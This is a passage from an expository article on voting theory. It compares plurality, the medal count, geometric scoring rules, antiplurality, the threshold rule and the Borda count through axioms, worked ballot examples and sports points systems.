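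The argument so far has used only the majority condition, which doesn't restrict how the rule breaks ties. Plurality with ties broken by Borda points satisfies that condition, but removing a majority winner can change its ranking of the other candidates. For example, if three ballots rank w, a, b, c and two rank w, b, c, a, then a, b and c have no first places, and Borda points put b ahead of a by 7 to 6. Without w, a has three of the five first places and wins.

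Independence of unanimous winners rules this out, because it lets us extend the argument from each list to the next. If the first r − 1 lists compare first places, then second places, and so on, candidates who are still tied after them have equally many of each of the top r − 1 places, so only places r and below can separate them. We can then put the same r − 1 candidates at the top of every ballot, in the same order, and rebuild the earlier examples underneath. Neither a nor b takes any of the top r − 1 places, so they reach the rth list tied.

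Removing the top candidates one by one cannot change the order of a and b, because each is a unanimous winner when it is removed. At the end a is the majority winner, so it must be ranked ahead of b. The same two contradictions then show that the rth list compares numbers of rth places. The lists also cannot run out early. If they did, two neighbours on a single ballot would tie, but removing everyone above them makes the upper one a unanimous winner, which must be ranked ahead.

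The theorem does not assume independence of unanimous losers, although the medal count satisfies that too.

Dropping any premise lets in other methods:

- Without the majority condition, every geometric rule qualifies.
- Without independence of unanimous winners, plain plurality qualifies, and so does plurality with the Borda tie-break.
- Without the restriction to generalised scoring rules, the Kemeny rule qualifies. Moving a majority winner to the top of a ranking always lowers the number of disagreements, so Kemeny puts that candidate first. Yet on Weber's twelve ballots it ranks the candidates C, B, A, and the medal count ranks them A, B, C.

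Someone who finds the third premise too technical can replace it by anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement, thanks to Smith's theorem.

### Why other conditions lead to plain plurality

Plain plurality has several characterisations. Merlin presents those of Jeffrey Richelson (1978), Stephen Ching (1996) and Dominique Lepelley (1992). Two later ones are in Sekiguchi's *A characterization of the plurality rule* (2012) and Goto's *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026). All five concern methods that return only winners, and all assume anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement. The table shows what else each one assumes, with the medal-count theorem for comparison.

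| Theorem | Further conditions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Richelson | Continuity; removing a Pareto-dominated candidate never changes the winners | Plurality |
| Ching | The same, without continuity | Plurality |
| Lepelley | Continuity; a majority winner wins | Plurality |
| Sekiguchi | Only the top candidate on each ballot matters; a lone voter's favourite wins | Plurality |
| Goto | Adding a candidate directly below an existing one on every ballot never changes the winners | Plurality |
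| Kondratev and colleagues | Independence of unanimous winners; a majority winner comes first | Medal count |

Lepelley's theorem is the most similar result, and it has the same condition on majority winners. In both theorems, this condition makes plurality the first list. In Lepelley's theorem, continuity then rules out any further lists, so ties remain unbroken. Independence of unanimous winners instead requires further lists and determines what they are. An organiser's choice between plurality and the medal count therefore depends on whether they prefer continuity or independence of unanimous winners.

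In Richelson and Ching's condition, a candidate is Pareto-dominated if the same rival beats them on every ballot. The condition therefore covers every unanimous loser. It also covers many candidates ranked between two others on some ballots, and in those cases it conflicts with any rule that takes lower places into account.

Two ballots are enough to show the conflict. One ranks x above y and the other ranks y above x, so x and y tie. Suppose we add a candidate z directly below x on both ballots, which become x, z, y and y, x, z. Then x has a first and a second place, while y has a first and a third. The medal count picks x, but plurality still gives a tie. Since x dominates z, Richelson and Ching's condition requires x and y to stay tied, which excludes the medal count.

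Goto uses the same kind of addition to show that nothing except plurality can pass. Take three ballots ranking a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b, on which everyone ties. Put x directly below a on each, giving a, x, b, c and b, c, a, x and c, a, x, b. The original three must still tie under every list the rule uses, tie-breaking lists included. Their totals are

- a: s₁ + s₂ + s₃
- b: s₁ + s₃ + s₄
- c: s₁ + s₂ + s₄

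These are equal only if second, third and fourth place all receive the same score. By contrast, independence of unanimous winners requires a to finish above b on the single ballot w, a, b, although neither comes first.

Geometric rules with a finite p break the condition more seriously than the medal count does, because adding a weaker copy of a candidate can reverse a strict result. Suppose u voters rank x above y and u + 1 rank y above x, so y wins. If z is then added directly below x on every ballot, x leads y by u − p points. With p = 1 and u = 2, this is Goto's example against Borda, in which x overtakes y by 7 to 6. A party that can enter weaker copies of its candidate can therefore gain under any finite p, given enough voters. Under the medal count it can gain only by breaking ties, and under plurality it gains nothing.

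Plurality's immunity depends on every voter preferring the original to the copy. If some voters prefer the copy, it splits first places with the original, which is plurality's best-known weakness. Goto also considers copies that a fixed share of voters, more than none but less than all, rank above the original. With four or more candidates, the only scoring rule that keeps the right winners among the original candidates for every such copy is the one that ties all candidates.

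Sekiguchi's condition excludes the medal count more directly, by requiring that lower places not matter. Goodin and List (2006), in *A conditional defense of plurality rule*, build this requirement into the ballot, on which each voter names one candidate. Plurality is then the only method that satisfies May's conditions for two options, extended to many. Merlin argues that an earlier theorem of this type gives no reason to prefer plurality to the Borda count, because the Borda count cannot be defined on such ballots.

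### How many first places guarantee victory

Under a finite p, a majority of first places may not be enough. Suppose a has a share q of them. The worst that can happen to a is to come last on all the other ballots, while a single rival b comes second whenever a is first and first whenever a is last. On each ballot that a tops, a gains s₁ − s₂ on b, and on each of the others a loses s₁ − s_k. So a is sure to win exactly when q is larger than

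(s₁ − s_k) / ((s₁ − s_k) + (s₁ − s₂)).

Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, credit this formula to Baharad and Nitzan and extend it to majorities who agree on a set of favourites but not on their order. For a geometric rule with three candidates, the formula becomes (1 + p)/(1 + 2p), which is 2/3 under Borda (p = 1) and 3/5 at p = 2, and falls towards 1/2 as p grows.

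| p | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 10 candidates | Limit for many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 75% | 87.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 63.6% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 52.6% | 52.6% | 52.6% |

For p above 1, the share of races an athlete must win to be sure of the championship approaches p/(2p − 1) as the field grows. At p = 2, anyone who wins more than two thirds of the races is champion, whatever the size of the field. Under Borda, and for every p below 1, an athlete who wins any share short of all the races can still miss the championship if enough athletes take part.

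These shares are for the worst case. In the five-ballot election, A has three of the five first places and wins when p exceeds 1.618. But with four candidates, three first places out of five guarantee a win only when p exceeds 1 + √3, about 2.73.

In a small electorate, a finite p can protect every majority winner. With three candidates and an odd number of ballots n, the formula gives p > (n − 1)/2, roughly half the value needed for the full medal count. In *Characterizing plurality using the majoritarian condition*, Heckelman (2020) works out such limits on group size for scoring rules in general. With three candidates, the points used in Nauru (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) are the geometric rule at p = 3, so they protect majority winners among three or five voters, while Borda fails to do so even with three voters.

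### Champions who never win a race

Conversely, Kondratev and colleagues show that for every finite p, a candidate with no first places can come first overall. With k candidates and k − 1 ballots, let a come second on every ballot, and let each of the others take first, third, fourth and every lower place once. For example, at p = 2 with four candidates, the ballots could be b, a, c, d; c, a, d, b; and d, a, b, c. First to fourth place earn 7, 3, 1 and 0 points, so a wins with 9 points to 8 for each of the others.

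This works whenever second place earns more than the average of all the places. Fey proves the converse in *Group Support and Top-Heavy Rules*. If second place earns less than the average, a candidate without a first place has a below-average total, so another candidate must be ahead. Fey calls such rules top-heavy. They are the only scoring rules that pick a lone voter's favourite and satisfy group support, which requires that whenever a candidate wins, the voters can be divided into two groups, one of which would also have chosen that candidate. Applying this condition repeatedly leads to a single voter who ranks the winner first.

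For a fixed number of candidates, a large enough finite p prevents a candidate with no first places from winning. p must exceed 1 with three candidates, 1 + √2 (about 2.41) with four, and about 19 with twenty.

Emilio Alzamora won the 125cc title in the 1999 motorcycle Grand Prix season without winning any of the sixteen races. He came second five times and third five times, and finished with 227 points to Marco Melandri's 226. Melandri and Masao Azuma each won five races, but Melandri scored nothing in four races and Azuma finished with 190 points. The medal count would have ranked Alzamora below every race winner, and Melandri above Azuma because Melandri had two second places and Azuma had none.

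The gaps of 5 and 4 at the top of that season's points list match a geometric rule at p = 1.25. If all fifteen scoring places had followed a geometric rule, with nothing for lower places, Alzamora would have beaten Melandri at p = 1.2 and lost to him at p = 1.3, with the order changing just below p = 1.25. Kondratev and colleagues do not fault Alzamora's title as an achievement, since consistency is a merit, but they point out that spectators want to see competitors try to win the race.

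Bernie Ecclestone, then head of the Formula One Group, made the same complaint about Formula One in 2008. He argued that drivers had stopped overtaking because they did not need to, and that a driver in second place would not risk leaving the track for two more points but would for a gold medal. He proposed to decide the title by the medal count, extended to fourth places and below.

The drawback is that, by the majority condition, a driver who wins just over half of the races, all early in the season, is champion with almost half of the season left. The FIA, the sport's governing body, applied the medals to past championships and found that 14 would have ended earlier and 8 later. This is only a rough guide, because drivers would have raced differently under other rules. Csató has since simulated the trade-off.

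Within the geometric family, the two goals conflict more as the field grows. With four athletes, the smallest p that prevents a winless champion is 2.41, and an athlete then needs about 61% of the wins to guarantee the title. With twenty athletes, p has to be about 19 to prevent a winless champion, and 51% of the wins guarantees the title.

Scoring rules outside the family can avoid this. One such rule gives 2 points for first place, 0 for last and 1 for every place in between. A winless athlete then earns at most the average score and can at best tie for the title. To be sure of the title, an athlete must win more than two thirds of the events, whatever the size of the field. However, all the middle places earn the same, which violates both independence conditions and gives an athlete in tenth place no reason to try for ninth.

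## Generalised antiplurality and the majority loser

Reversing every ballot turns a geometric rule with ratio p into the one with ratio 1/p. Since the family approaches the medal count as p grows, it approaches the medal count's mirror image as p falls towards 0. With three candidates, second place is worth 0.9 of a first place at p = 1/9 and 0.99 at p = 1/99, so the points approach antiplurality's (1, 1, 0). The rankings approach those of generalised antiplurality, also called the threshold rule, which first compares candidates by their number of last places.

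### Counting penalties

When p is below 1, penalties are easier to work with than points. The penalty is 1 for last place, p for second-to-last, p² for the place above that, and so on, and the candidate with the lowest total wins. Subtracting each penalty from 1 gives the geometric points up to a constant factor, so the rankings are the same.

At p = 1/10 the penalties with four candidates are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In the five-ballot election this gives:

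| Candidate | Last places | Third | Second | First | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.230 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.022 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.003 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.300 |

Each digit counts how often the candidate finishes in a particular place, so comparing the totals digit by digit from the left gives the same result as the threshold rule. With ten or more ballots, a digit could overflow, so p may have to be smaller.

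Any p of at most 1/n gives exactly the threshold rule on n ballots. This follows from the result for the medal count. Reversing the ballots and using the ratio 1/p, which is at least n, gives the medal count on the reversed ballots. That count puts the candidate with the most original last places at the top and breaks ties by second-to-last places. Turning this ranking upside down gives the threshold rule.

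No fixed p above 0 gives generalised antiplurality for every number of ballots, just as no finite p always gives the medal count. Reversing the ballots in the three-candidate example for the medal count shows that, with n ballots, p must be below 1/(n − 1), or 0.01 for 101 ballots.

### Borda's 21 voters

Borda's memoir describes an election with 21 voters in which eight put A first, seven put B first and six put C first. All thirteen voters who put B or C first put A last. Plurality elects A, who is a majority loser, meaning a candidate whom more than half of the ballots rank last. Kondratev and colleagues note that people often date the beginning of modern social choice theory to this memoir.

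Suppose A's eight supporters all put B second. Then eight voters rank the candidates A, B, C, seven rank them B, C, A and six rank them C, B, A. With 1 + p points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, A gets 8 + 8p points, B gets 21 + 7p and C gets 13 + 6p.

| p | Points | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3, 2, 0 | 24 | 49 | 32 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 16 | 28 | 19 | B, C, A |
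| 3 | 4, 1, 0 | 32 | 42 | 31 | B, A, C |
| 13 | 14, 1, 0 | 112 | 112 | 91 | A and B tie, then C |
| 20 | 21, 1, 0 | 168 | 161 | 133 | A, B, C |

The majority loser, A, overtakes C at p = 2.5 and B at p = 13, so it wins only when p is above 13. These cut-offs come from setting pairs of totals equal, and neither Borda nor Kondratev and colleagues give them.

The value 13 depends on how A's supporters rank the other two. If one of them puts B second and seven put C second, all three candidates tie on 56 points at p = 6, and A wins at any higher p. No other split lets A win at a smaller p. So on Borda's numbers the majority loser can win only when p is well above 1, but for any p above 1 there are other profiles on which a majority loser wins.

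### Which rules can elect a majority loser

Kondratev and colleagues proved that a scoring rule independent of both unanimous winners and unanimous losers never ranks a majority loser first if and only if p is at most 1.

The proof compares the majority loser's total score with the average total. With last place worth 0, a majority loser scores nothing on more than half of the ballots and at most the first-place score on the rest, so its total is less than half of what a unanimous winner would get. If the average score on a ballot is at least half the first-place score, the majority loser's total is below average, so some other candidate is ahead.

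For p at most 1, the average score is always at least half the first-place score. We can pair first place with last, second place with second-to-last, and so on. Moving from first place to second loses the top gap, while moving from last place to second-to-last gains the bottom gap, which is at least as big. Second and second-to-last together are therefore worth at least as much as first and last together. The same argument works for every pair, so each pair averages at least half the first-place score. Kondratev and colleagues prove the same inequality with calculus.

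When p is above 1, the bottom gaps are smaller than the top ones, and with three or more candidates the average falls below half. A majority loser can then win if it comes first on almost half of the ballots and the other candidates share the remaining places evenly. At p = 2, with points 3, 1 and 0, thirteen ballots are enough:

| Number of ballots | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | x, b, c |
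| 2 | x, c, b |
| 3 | b, c, x |
| 4 | c, b, x |

Here x wins with 18 points, against 17 each for b and c, although seven of the thirteen ballots put x last.

The closer p is to 1, the more ballots the paradox requires. With three candidates, x needs more than (p + 2)/(p − 1) first places, which means at least 17 ballots at p = 1.5 and at least 65 at p = 1.1. The paradox is easier to produce with more candidates. With ten candidates and p = 1.1, the same calculation rules it out only for fewer than nine ballots.

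Without the two independence conditions, any scoring rule whose average score is at least halfway between the scores for first and last place also satisfies the majority loser criterion. One example is 5, 4, 1, 0, whose largest gap is in the middle. Two others each satisfy only one of the independence conditions: Borda with an extra point for everyone but the last-placed candidate, and the rule with gaps 1, 2, 3 and so on from the top down. Kondratev and colleagues use them to show that neither condition follows from the other premises. The Kemeny rule isn't a scoring rule but meets every other condition in the theorem.

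Most points lists used in sport fail the halfway test. Biathlon's 2014/15 points average about 22 with 40 starters, which is below the halfway point of 30.5 between the scores for first and last place. An athlete who came last in most of the races could therefore win the title by winning the others. Kondratev and colleagues think this may be acceptable in sport, where a sprinter with three false starts and one world record is still the fastest. It is harder to defend in an election, because the usual argument for voting is that the majority's will should count. They add that a group of friends will soon break up if it keeps getting recommendations for films that most of its members detest.

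### Putting the majority loser last

A rule that never ranks a majority loser first can still rank it second. Suppose three voters rank the candidates B, C, A and two rank them A, B, C. A is the majority loser because three of the five voters rank it last. Under Borda, B has 8 points, A has 4 and C has 3, so C finishes below A even though only two voters rank C last. For general p, A gets 2 + 2p points and C gets 3, so A is last only when p is below 1/2.

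The requirement gets stricter as the number of voters grows. With three candidates and an odd number of ballots n, a geometric rule always puts a majority loser last only if p is below 2/(n − 1). This bound is 0.5 for five ballots and 0.02 for 101, so no single positive p guarantees that a majority loser comes last for every number of voters.

The threshold rule always puts a majority loser last, because a majority loser has more last places than all the other candidates together. Kondratev and colleagues proved that the threshold rule is the only generalised scoring rule that does this and is independent of unanimous losers.

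Their proof reduces the question to the one they had already answered for the medal count. From any generalised scoring rule f with these two properties, they build a second rule g that reverses every ballot, applies f, and reverses the result. The rule g is also a generalised scoring rule, and its lists are f's lists in reverse order with the signs changed. For example, 3, 1, 0 becomes 0, −1, −3, which is linearly equivalent to 3, 2, 0.

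A majority winner on the original ballots is a majority loser on the reversed ones, so f puts that candidate last and g puts it first. Similarly, g is independent of unanimous winners because f is independent of unanimous losers. The medal count is the only generalised scoring rule with both properties, so g is the medal count. Reversing g gives f, so f is the reversed medal count, which is the threshold rule.

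Plain antiplurality shows why the theorem needs the independence condition. It always puts a majority loser last, but adding a unanimous loser makes all the other candidates tie. Every geometric rule is independent of unanimous losers but fails to put a majority loser last on some profile. The Kemeny rule has both properties but is not a generalised scoring rule.

### Other routes to antiplurality

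Reversing the ballots does not turn every theorem about plurality into one about antiplurality. Most plurality theorems concern methods that return only winners, and reversing the ballots of such a method gives losers instead. Antiplurality therefore has its own characterisations. Endriss and Fioravanti list three, by Barberà and Dutta (1982), Baharad and Nitzan (2005, *The inverse plurality rule*) and Kurihara (2018). All three assume anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement. The table shows their other assumptions, with the theorem on majority losers for comparison.

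| Theorem | Further conditions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Barberà and Dutta | A winner who moves up a ballot still wins; reordering the candidates above the winner on a ballot changes nothing | Antiplurality |
| Baharad and Nitzan | Continuity; every minority group has some veto power | Antiplurality |
| Kurihara | Only the last candidate on each ballot matters; a lone voter's last choice does not win | Antiplurality |
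| Kondratev and colleagues | Independence of unanimous losers; a majority loser comes last | Threshold rule |

The averaging argument helps to explain why a condition about vetoes leads to antiplurality. A candidate is certain to lose once enough voters rank it last to keep its total below the candidates' average. Among score lists that run from 1 for first place to 0 for last, (1, ..., 1, 0) has the highest average, so a smaller minority can block a candidate under it than under any other.

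Kurihara's two conditions mirror Sekiguchi's for plurality, except that the one about a lone voter is weaker. With one voter, antiplurality ties every candidate except the one ranked last, so Kurihara can require only that this candidate lose. The proof needs neither continuity nor the theorem that derives scoring rules from reinforcement. But the requirement that only last places matter rules out from the start both the threshold rule and any attempt to break ties among candidates who are equally often last.

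Antiplurality is also the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and three conditions based on what a single voter would choose. First, a ballot matters only through the set of candidates who would win if its voter were alone. Second, a lone voter facing two candidates gets the one they prefer. Third, adding a candidate whom the lone voter ranks first makes that candidate a winner too and changes nothing else. The third condition is close to independence of unanimous winners, but it makes the newcomer tie with the existing winners, whereas independence of unanimous winners would put the newcomer alone in first place. This is why it leads to the rule without tie-breaking.

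In 2010, Fuad Aleskerov, Vyacheslav Chistyakov and Valery Kalyagin proved a theorem about the threshold rule for voters who grade candidates instead of ranking them. Their conditions include that better grades must help a candidate and that no number of high grades can make up for one lowest grade. The conditions do not involve reinforcement or the removal of candidates. The theorem assumes that bad grades outweigh good ones, whereas Kondratev and colleagues derive this from the treatment of majority losers and unanimous losers. Someone who doubts the priority of last places will find Kondratev and colleagues' theorem more informative, because its premises do not mention that priority.

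Kurihara's thesis, *Essays on individual and social choice theories with desirability*, also characterises the rule that adds a point for each first place and subtracts one for each last place. This is equivalent to scoring with the list 2, 1, ..., 1, 0 from the discussion of winless champions. The characterisation uses neutrality, continuity, reinforcement and the condition that all candidates tie whenever each has as many first places as last places. The rule never elects a majority loser.

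### The unhappiest voter

Kondratev and colleagues wrote with sport in mind and said little about values of p below 1. They suggest group recommendation as a possible use, such as picking one film for several friends. Borda gives the group the best average rank, the threshold rule protects its least happy member, and values of p in between ought to balance the two aims. Kondratev and colleagues did not test this against other ways of balancing them, such as dropping every option that somebody rates below a fixed minimum and then averaging.

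Suppose five friends are choosing among three films. Four rank them a, b, c and the fifth ranks them c, b, a. Borda picks a, with 8 points to b's 5. The threshold rule picks b, which everyone ranks second. With these rankings, a wins when p is above 1/4. With three options, 1/p is the number of people who must move up from second choice to first to make up for one person's drop from second to last, so a group can choose its rule by agreeing on that number.

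Protecting the least happy member can mean two things. The maximin rule, which Ronan Congar and Vincent Merlin have characterised, ranks candidates by their worst position on any ballot, however many voters put them there. Antiplurality ranks candidates by how few voters put them last. The threshold rule combines both ideas. If a's worst position is better than b's, it puts a ahead, and if their worst positions are the same, it favours the one that fewer voters put there. Plain antiplurality is much cruder in small groups. When five friends choose among ten films, at least five films are never ranked last, and antiplurality ties all of them.

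In larger electorates the aim is usually to protect minorities. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, describe a conflict between finding a candidate who is as good as possible for as many voters as possible and avoiding one who is very bad for some group. Antiplurality does well on the second aim. With k candidates, the average candidate is last on 1/k of the ballots, so a candidate whom more than 1/k of the voters rank last can't win. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) calls this the minority criterion, and Lederer calls it minority rejection.

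For every geometric rule, the averaging argument gives the share of last places that is certain to keep a candidate from winning, even if all the other voters put that candidate first. The table shows these shares.

| p | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 33.3% | 25% | 10% |
| 1/10 | 36.4% | 27.7% | 11.1% |
| 1/2 | 44.4% | 39.3% | 19.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
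| 2 | 55.6% | 60.7% | 80.2% |

*Scoring rules* shows that, under a technical condition, a closely related number is enough to identify a scoring rule. This number is the size of the smallest coalition that can veto a candidate whom everyone else prefers. With three candidates, the share in the table alone determines p.

The same numbers are the best argument against the lower half of the family. Suppose there are ten candidates and five voters, p = 1/2, and four voters put x first while the fifth puts x last. First place earns 511 points and last place earns none, so x has 2,044 points. The average total is 2,048.5, so x cannot win. For any p below 1, the share of voters needed to block a candidate shrinks towards zero as the number of candidates grows. This may suit five friends choosing a film to watch together, but it looks much worse in a national election with a dozen candidates, where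 a small party's voters could block anyone by agreeing to rank them last.

Supporters of veto methods can reply that other methods spread this power more fairly. In *k-Approval Veto*, each voter approves a fixed number of top candidates and later casts the same number of vetoes, which are processed one at a time. Changing the number of approvals moves the method between one that starts from first places and one that gives every group vetoes in proportion to its size. The method also trades support against protection with a single parameter, but it doesn't simply add up points.

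The threshold rule is independent of unanimous losers, but removing other losing candidates can change the winner. *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions* (2016) shows this, and also shows that a winner who moves up a ballot still wins. In the five-ballot election, the order with all four candidates is C, B, A, D. If D withdraws, C becomes last on two ballots and B on only one, and the order becomes B, A, C. Independence of unanimous losers does not rule this out, because D was last on only two of the five ballots.

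A more serious problem arises when voters expect others to use their vetoes tactically. Suppose 51 voters rank the candidates a, b, c and 49 rank them b, a, c. The threshold rule elects a. If the 49 move a to the bottom, b wins because no one ranks b last. If the 51 respond by moving b to the bottom, c wins as the only candidate no one ranks last, although all 100 voters consider c the worst.

This kind of burying also works under Borda, where the 49 voters can elect b if the others vote honestly. If both sides bury, a still wins under Borda, with 102 points to 100 for c and 98 for b. On the same ballots, c wins at every p below 49/51, or about 0.96. Nobody can misreport a ranking that comes from race results, so this does not affect a youth league that wants to discourage reckless driving. It matters a great deal for elections, and the smaller p is, the more the result depends on voters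 reporting their last choices honestly.

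## The Borda count and the conditions that single it out

Geometric rules with p above 1 can elect a majority loser, and those with p below 1 let ever smaller minorities block a candidate as the number of candidates grows. The Borda count (p = 1) avoids both problems. Several theorems single it out among all scoring rules, based on quite different ideas of what a good rule should do.

### Reading the ballots the wrong way round

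Saari and Barney (2003) tell a story about a departmental election with three candidates. The voters ranked the candidates from best to worst, but the chair read the lists as running from worst to best, and so announced the candidate who scored highest on the reversed rankings. The same candidate won the correct recount.

Kondratev and colleagues retell the story to introduce reversal symmetry, the condition that a sole winner cannot remain the sole winner when we reverse every ballot. Plurality violates it on Borda's 21 ballots, where A has both the most first places and the most last places.

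Among geometric rules, only Borda, which is its own counterpart on reversed ballots, meets the condition. For any other p, a few ballots are enough to produce the chair's mistake:

- If p is above 1, take the ballots x, b, c and x, c, b and b, c, x and c, b, x. Candidate x leads each rival by p − 1 points.
- If p is below 1, take b, x, c and c, x, b. Candidate x leads each rival by 1 − p points.

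Turning either set of ballots upside down gives back the same set, so x is the sole winner both times.

### What reversal symmetry leaves open

Reversal symmetry alone is a weak condition. Saari and Barney found that, when points are scaled to run from 1 for first place to 0 for last, a scoring rule has reversal symmetry exactly when each place and its mirror image, counted from the other end, are worth 1 point together. Equivalently, the gaps between consecutive places must be the same whether read from the top or the bottom. Borda satisfies this condition, but so do the points 5, 4, 1, 0, with gaps 1, 3, 1, and the points 2, 1, 1, 0, with gaps 1, 0, 1. Llamazares and Peña (2015) gave a formal proof of Saari and Barney's result for a stronger variant of reversal symmetry.

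With such lists, a candidate's total on n ballots and its total on the reversed ballots add up to n. Reversing the ballots therefore reverses the whole ranking, while the condition concerns only the top of it.

To see why no other list works, suppose some mirror pairs are worth more than others. Pick a pair worth more than the average, and put x in one of its two places on k − 1 ballots while the other candidates rotate through the remaining places. Then add the reverse of every ballot. Reversing all 2(k − 1) ballots gives the same set of ballots, in which x scores above the average and the other candidates tie below the average.

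For ten candidates, this leaves four of the eight numbers in the list free. For all field sizes up to ten, it leaves 16 of 36 free.

### Adding one independence condition

Kondratev and colleagues proved that Borda is the only scoring rule that satisfies reversal symmetry and either independence of unanimous winners or independence of unanimous losers. Characterizing the geometric family required both independence axioms.

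Independence of unanimous losers and the mirror condition together make all the gaps between consecutive scores equal, as in the Borda count. Under independence of unanimous losers, the gaps in the list for k candidates are the first k − 1 gaps of the longest list, up to a common factor. The mirror condition then makes the first gap equal to the second with three candidates, to the third with four, and so on.

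Kondratev and colleagues argue by induction on the number of candidates, without using the mirror result, and construct counterexample ballots at each step. With two candidates, the list must be (1, 0). With three, independence of unanimous losers fixes the top two entries, so the list is (2, 1, s) for some s below 1. On the four ballots above, x gets 4 + 2s points and the others 4 + s, so x wins twice if s is positive. On the two ballots, x gets 2 points and the others 2 + s, so x wins twice if s is negative. Hence s = 0.

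With four candidates the list is now (3, 2, 1, s), and six ballots settle each case:

| If s is above 0 | If s is below 0 |
|---|---|
| x, b, c, d | b, x, c, d |
| x, c, d, b | c, x, d, b |
| x, d, b, c | d, x, b, c |
| d, c, b, x | d, c, x, b |
| b, d, c, x | b, d, x, c |
| c, b, d, x | c, b, x, d |

In each column, the last three ballots are the first three reversed. In the left column, x gets 9 + 3s points and every rival gets 9 + s. In the right column, x gets 9 and every rival gets 9 + 2s. Again, some candidate wins both counts unless s = 0, and the same argument works with more candidates. If we assume independence of unanimous winners instead, the unknown number is at the top of the list and the argument is the same with top and bottom swapped.

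Borda with an extra point for every candidate except the last-placed one illustrates the right-hand column. It awards 4, 3, 2 and 0 points, and x wins with 15 points to 13 for each of the others, whether we read the ballots as cast or reversed.

Each premise is necessary. Every geometric rule except Borda satisfies both independence conditions but not reversal symmetry, while the points 5, 4, 1, 0 satisfy reversal symmetry but not the independence conditions. Dictatorship and the Kemeny rule satisfy all three conditions but are not scoring rules.

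How strongly the theorem supports Borda depends on whether "best" and "worst" should be opposite ends of one scale. On the four ballots where x is first twice and last twice, someone who cares mainly about wins can call x the best of the three, and someone who cares mainly about failures can call x the worst. Both judgements are reasonable, although Kondratev and colleagues joke that sports fans would burn down the stadium over the department's result. An organiser who has already decided that wins matter more than last places has no reason to want reversal symmetry.

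### Counting the candidates in between

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) takes another route. It starts from Arrow's condition that the collective order of a and b may depend only on how each ballot orders those two. Maskin accepts the usual reason for the condition, which is to prevent spoilers. Suppose 40% of voters rank Donald Trump first, John Kasich second and Marco Rubio third; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Plurality elects Trump, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump, because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

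Arrow's condition also excludes a sensitivity to strength of preference that Maskin wants to keep. Take 100 voters, of whom 45 rank the candidates x, z, y and 55 rank them y, x, z. Borda puts x ahead of y by 145 points to 110. If the 45 change their ballots to x, y, z, then y leads by 155 to 145. No voter has changed sides between x and y, so Arrow's condition forbids this reversal. But no voter ranks z first, and where the 45 place z is some evidence of how strongly they prefer x to y.

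Maskin makes this precise. Suppose an observer cannot tell the three candidates apart beforehand, and a voter's degrees of liking for them are 10, 7 and 0 in some order, with every order equally likely. If the voter ranks x above y with z in between, the voter's liking for x and y differs by 10. It differs by 3 if z is below both and by 7 if z is above both. Whatever the three numbers are, the difference is greatest when z is in between. Which of the other two cases gives the larger difference depends on the numbers, which the observer doesn't know.

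The modified independence condition applies to two profiles in which each voter keeps the same order of x and y and the same number of candidates between them. The result must then order x and y the same way in both profiles.

For scoring rules, Maskin's condition forces equal gaps between the points for neighbouring places. Candidates x and y tie on the ballots x, y, z and y, x, z. If the first ballot changes to z, x, y, their order on it and the number of candidates between them stay the same, so they must still tie. Twice the points for second place must therefore equal the points for first and third together. The same argument works for any two pairs of neighbouring places and any number of candidates. A geometric rule with three candidates gives x p points more than y when they are first and second, but 1 point more when they are second and third. Maskin's condition prohibits this difference.

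The argument is limited because an organiser with years of race times, unlike the observer, may know that the gap between first and second place is usually larger than the gap between second and third.

Borda's protection against spoilers is also narrow. Maskin treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last, and calls a candidate a spoiler if moving that candidate from the bottom of some ballots to the top reverses the order of two others. This can't happen under Borda, because the spoiler never comes between the two on any ballot. But a candidate who does come between two others can still affect their order, and in the seven-ballot example the withdrawal of a last-placed candidate reversed the whole Borda order.

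### Maskin's other conditions

Maskin does not assume a scoring rule. The theorem derives Borda from seven conditions, and dropping any one of them lets in some other method:

| Condition | Meaning | A method that fails only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method ranks the candidates on every profile | Pairwise majority voting, which can go round in a circle |
| Modified independence | As above | Run-off voting |
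| Anonymity | Who cast which ballot makes no difference | Borda with heavier weights for some voters |
| Neutrality | The candidates' names make no difference | Borda with a bonus for one candidate |
| Positive responsiveness | A candidate who gains on a rival on the ballots never loses ground to that rival in the result, and breaks a tie if some voters switch sides | Tying everyone always |
| Ranking consistency | If separate groups produce the same ranking without ties, its top candidate also wins when they vote together | A rule by Gabriel Gendler |
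| Continuity | If a is level with b or ahead on a series of profiles, the same holds for the profile they approach | Borda with certain ties broken |

Arrow's other two requirements, unanimity and the absence of a dictator, then follow. Ranking consistency is much weaker than reinforcement, since even instant run-off and the Kemeny rule satisfy it.

Maskin also replaces the list of voters with a continuum, the points from 0 to 1, so that only the share of voters with each ranking matters. Together with continuity, this guarantees that x and y tie exactly at some point as the lead shifts gradually from x to y. The proof works by locating these ties.

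The simplest case has only the ballots xyz, zxy and yzx. If a third of the voters cast each, neutrality and anonymity force a tie. Moving voters between the first two rankings does not change how x and y compare, because both rankings have x directly above y. So x and y tie whenever those two rankings together have two thirds of the votes, and positive responsiveness puts x ahead when they have more. The Borda count gives the same result, because each of those ballots gives x a lead of one point over y and each yzx ballot gives y a lead of two.

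On these three ballots, the order of x and y determines the distance between them. Arrow's original condition and Maskin's are therefore equivalent here, and Borda satisfies both.

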